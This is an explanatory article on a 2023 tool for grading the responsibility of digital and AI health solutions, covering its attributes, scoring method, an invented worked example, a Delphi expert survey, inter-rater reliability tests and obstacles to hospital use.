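In August 2023, six months after the review appeared, Lehoux's team published the Responsible DAI solutions Assessment Tool, which grades a single digital health solution. They modelled it on the RIH Tool, which Silva, Lefebvre and colleagues (2020) described in *Fostering Responsible Innovation in Health* and which scores health innovations of any kind on the nine attributes of Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH). The RIH Tool did not cover problems particular to software, such as how a company manages the data it collects, so the team used the review's 40 principles to find what was missing. According to the funder Obvia's project page, *Adapting the Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH) tool*, the new instrument is meant to help clinicians and managers pick out reliable applications and decide whether to work with new companies.

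### From 40 principles to a draft

Four researchers, including Lehoux, Rivard and Rocha de Oliveira, separately decided where each of the 40 principles belonged in the RIH Tool. A principle could go into the premises (which define responsibility), the screening criteria (which set minimum requirements) or the attributes (which assessors grade). The team then agreed on the changes through discussion.

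The team reworded some existing attributes to cover additional principles. For example, it added consent to the use of data to ethical, legal and social issues. Other principles had no counterpart, so the team wrote three new attributes: human agency, interoperability and data governance. It also split frugality and eco-responsibility into two attributes each, so that assessors grade software and hardware separately. These changes increased the number of attributes from nine to 14.

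The draft had a new exclusion criterion covering four problems: a business model built mainly on reselling data, deliberate deception, poor protection of personal data, and AI that relies on biased data. In the finished tool the criterion is called "nondisclosure of key DAI risks". A developer must still refrain from selling user data, but on security and bias it only has to disclose what it has done. Disclosure is easier for assessors to check, because anyone can read a privacy policy but few outsiders can inspect training data. It is also easier to satisfy, since a company with weak security could pass by describing it accurately.

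After a first round of expert comments, the team dropped the premise "AI for good is not automatically responsible" and a screening criterion called "relevance of digitalization", which presumably checked whether a problem needs a digital solution at all. It added a premise that solutions should tangibly improve current ways of working. This partly overlaps with the dropped criterion, but a premise, unlike a screening criterion, cannot stop an assessment. *A Responsible AI Readiness Framework for Digital Self-Management Platforms* (Kang, Lee and Gim, 2026) is stricter and includes a gate at which developers must show that AI adds clinically meaningful value beyond fixed rules.

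### How an assessment works

The finished tool has four premises: responsibility depends on where people use a solution, responsibility means aiming for collective benefits, digital solutions affect the determinants of health, and digital solutions should bring tangible improvements.

Assessors then apply five screening criteria, and failing any one makes the overall score invalid. The solution must fit the definition of a digital health solution, have proof that it is safe and effective, be generally available, and pass the nondisclosure criterion. The fifth criterion probably excludes companies that harm people, animals or the environment, since the RIH Tool has this exclusion and Lehoux and colleagues do not report removing it.

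A solution that passes gets a grade from A, a high degree of responsibility, to D, no particular signs of it, on each attribute. These five are new or rewritten for software:

| Attribute | What an assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Human agency | Users can understand the outputs, discuss them with staff, act on their own goals without pressure, and have complaints acted on |
| Care-centric interoperability | The solution fits users' data practices and existing systems, lets data follow the patient, and can evolve securely |
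| Data governance | The organisation has an accountable data officer or committee, staff training, protection tied to standards, and auditable reporting |
| Software frugality | The software is affordable, focuses on core functions, and suits local digital capacity |
| Software eco-responsibility | Developers use energy-saving programming methods, efficient computers, and low-emission data centres |

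The other nine attributes come from the RIH Tool, and two of them, frugality and eco-responsibility, now apply to hardware. Hardware counts only if it exists to support the solution and the solution cannot work without it. A finger sensor that records a heart trace through a smartphone counts, but the smartphone does not. This rule keeps the assessment manageable, though it leaves out the environmental impact of phones and tablets.

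In the RIH Tool, an A is worth 5 points, a B 4, a C 2 and a D 1. The overall score is the average over the n attributes that assessors could grade:

score = (points₁ + points₂ + … + pointsₙ) / n

Moving from a C to a B raises the score twice as much as moving between any other two adjacent grades. An average of 4.1 or more means that almost all features of responsible innovation are present, 3.1 to 4.0 means that many are, 2.1 to 3.0 that few are, and 2.0 or less that almost none are. The menstrual cup from the 2018 paper scored 4.6, and an implantable defibrillator scored 2.3.

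Silva and colleagues consider a score meaningful only if assessors found information on at least seven of the nine attributes and their sources average at least 2 points for quality. The producer's own documents earn 1 point, reports from governments or independent bodies earn 2, and peer-reviewed research earns 3. When the team tried the RIH Tool on 25 innovations, 22 met the first condition but only 9 met the second, so most of the scores were too poorly supported to act on.

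In a formal assessment, two to five people with research skills grade the digital solution separately, then go back to the evidence to agree on each grade rather than averaging them. This is a lot to ask of a busy clinic. A hospital can also use the tool less formally, as a brief for designing or buying software.

### An invented example

Suppose a company makes an AI app that warns people with asthma of an attack. A published trial found the app safe and effective, and it is on general sale. The company has no record of misconduct and does not sell user data. It publishes its security measures and explains how it corrected for having few older patients in its training data. The app passes screening, but if the company sold its users' data, the assessment would stop at that stage.

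The app shows which readings set off a warning, offers a helpline, lets users overrule its advice, and has an ombudsman for complaints. It has all four features of human agency, so it gets an A. It is cheap and simple but fails without a constant connection, so it has two of the three features of software frugality and gets a B. It uses only one of the three environmental practices, a low-emission data centre, and gets a C. These grades follow the RIH Tool's scale for frugality, where having all three features earns an A and having none earns a D.

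The app needs no special hardware, so 12 attributes apply. The calculation below uses invented grades for the other nine and assumes that the newer tool keeps the RIH Tool's points.

| Grade | Attributes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human agency, health relevance, responsiveness, level and intensity of care | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| B | Software frugality, health inequalities, interoperability, data governance | 4 × 4 = 16 |
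| C | Software eco-responsibility, inclusiveness, ethical, legal and social issues | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| D | Business model | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| **Score** | | **43 / 12 = 3.6** |

The app has "many" features of responsible innovation. But if the assessors relied on the company's own documents for six attributes, official reports for four and journal articles for two, their sources would average 20/12, or about 1.7. Under the RIH Tool's rule, the app's score of 3.6 would then not be meaningful.

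An average can also hide a serious weakness. An app with a D for software eco-responsibility and an A for everything else would score 4.7, well inside the top band. Silva and colleagues weighted all attributes equally because they found no strong evidence that some matter more than others. They want assessors to report each grade on a scorecard, but a purchasing manager who looks only at the overall score would still miss the D.

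### The expert survey

In 2022 Lehoux and colleagues put the new parts of the tool to experts in a two-round online Delphi survey. They invited 799 people, 755 of whom had written documents that the team screened for the review. Twenty-six completed the first round and 14 the second. An item reached consensus if it met three conditions:

- at least 51% of the experts rated it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale
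- the standard deviation of the ratings was no more than 1.5
- the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings, was no more than 1

The third condition is stricter than the first. Of the 16 items that failed in the first round, 13 had the required majority and failed only because the middle half of their ratings was too spread out.

Six of 22 items reached consensus in the first round and 16 of 20 in the second, for a total of 22 of 26, or 85%. The 26 items exclude three that the team withdrew after the first round. Including them would give 22 of 29, or 76%. Such surveys normally drop items that experts reject, so 85% fairly describes the items the team kept.

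The experts did not reach consensus on four items: the applicability of the nondisclosure criterion, the clarity of interoperability, the clarity of the premise on determinants of health, and the scale for software eco-responsibility. The disagreement about nondisclosure matters because that criterion can end an assessment by itself. The team revised the tool in response to the experts' comments but held no third round, so the panel never rated the final wording.

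The panel was small and mostly academic. Of the 26 experts in the first round, 21 worked in higher education and one in a health care facility, although some of the academics may also treat patients. None of the 26 was based in Africa or South America, which is a problem because the tool's first premise is that responsibility depends on the setting. Lehoux and colleagues consider the panel large enough for a Delphi survey, but a few second-round results depend on only nine or ten ratings. The 3.3% response rate is probably a bigger problem, because people who already liked the approach may have been the most likely to respond.

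### Agreement between raters

The team next tested whether two people would give the same solution the same grades. Rivard and Rocha de Oliveira separately scored 25 real solutions, 13 with AI and 12 without. The team measured their agreement with Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for agreement by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, the two raters agreed for 11 of the 13 AI solutions (85%) on whether the developer had disclosed how it dealt with bias. The published coefficient of 0.79 implies an estimated chance agreement of about 26%, since (0.846 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.79. A coefficient of 0.79 is "substantial" agreement on the scale the team used. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few solutions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.

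Agreement on the five attributes in the table above was "almost perfect", with coefficients from 0.84 to 0.99. For these grades the team used a weighted version of the coefficient, which counts near misses, such as an A from one rater and a B from the other, as partial agreement. Agreement on human agency was only "moderate" at first, but the coefficient was 0.96 after the team rewrote the definition and repeated the test.

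These results probably overstate how well two hospital teams would agree. Both raters had coded the review's principles and helped to develop the tool, so they knew what each grade meant. They also worked from the same prepared excerpts, whereas hospital teams would have to gather their own facts, which might differ. Silva and colleagues add that Gwet's coefficient tends to give higher values than other measures of agreement.

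Start-ups often published too little information to grade, so Lehoux adapted material from other developers' websites until every solution had a complete file. That is acceptable for testing whether the scales are clear, but some of the files no longer described a real product, and filling the gaps removed a problem that an actual assessor would face. In the 2020 trial of the RIH Tool, the raters could find information on eco-responsibility for only 44% of the innovations.

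The 2023 test also left out the attributes taken from the RIH Tool. The evidence for their reliability comes from the 2020 trial, in which agreement was lower for inclusiveness (0.74) and health inequalities (0.63).

In practice, an assessment depends heavily on what developers choose to publish. Lehoux and colleagues accept that developers' public statements are weak evidence, but argue that a public commitment at least gives others something to hold a company to. They also advise repeating the assessment after any major change in the product or its ownership, because larger firms often buy start-ups.

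Even perfect agreement between raters would show only that they apply the tool consistently. The 2023 paper contains no evidence that the tool improves care, because it does not compare hospitals that use the tool with similar hospitals that do not.

### Use since 2023

There is little sign so far that hospitals have taken up the tool. In April 2026 the journal's page for Lehoux and colleagues' paper listed four citing works, one of them by members of the same team. Judging by their titles, none of the four reports a hospital applying the tool, though such lists are usually incomplete. Another of the four, Jacob, Brasier and colleagues' *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts* (2025), sets out its own criteria for AI tools that clinicians use, including interoperability and accountability.

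The older RIH framework seems to have had more influence. In the 2025 abstract *OP53 An Actionable And Legible Toolbox For The Appraisal Of Healthcare Innovations*, Plamondon, Ganache and colleagues, including Lehoux, report that the Québec institute that appraises drugs and health technologies has drawn on RIH in revising its own framework. Undated course slides from Biolab turn the RIH attributes into a yes-or-no table for discussing AI in health. The team may not know how many people use even the RIH Tool, since In Fieri's online guide includes a six-question survey to find out.

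### Obstacles inside a hospital

A hospital could apply the tool perfectly and still be unable to act on the result. For *To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles* (2024), Alami, Lehoux and colleagues interviewed 29 people connected with a large teaching hospital in Québec, including managers, clinicians, patients, lawyers and technology suppliers. The interviews took place between March and July 2021, before the tool existed, so they don't test it, but they do show the obstacles its users would face.

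Interviewees generally agreed that the hospital did not consider eco-responsibility when choosing digital technology. Environmental impact was not a criterion in public procurement law, and the hospital lacked the expertise to judge it. One interviewee described a supplier that took legal action because only its competitor met the hospital's environmental criteria. The hospital could give a greener supplier a 10% preference when two products offered the same benefits at the same price, but this almost never happened.

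Procurement law also kept the hospital from favouring suppliers with a social mission. Several suppliers were start-ups funded by venture capital, and one withdrew its product after an investment fund bought the company. The hospital had to pay another supplier to access its own data. Many staff associated frugality with low quality, and some thought it was incompatible with clinical standards.

A different rule limited inclusiveness. Québec does not let hospitals pay patients for taking part in projects other than research. A single mother from a poor area asked for grocery coupons so she could join one project, and the hospital had to refuse. Patients who do take part are more often retired, educated or well off.

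Alami and colleagues call the 2023 tool a promising basis for analysing digital technologies and suggest building it into formal health technology assessment. Alami and Lehoux both helped create the tool, so this endorsement is not independent. Alami and colleagues studied one hospital in a publicly funded system, and private hospitals may be freer to choose suppliers. Still, many of the obstacles they found are laws and funding rules that only governments can change. One manager thought that regulators and government agencies should carry out the environmental assessments themselves and pass the results to hospitals.
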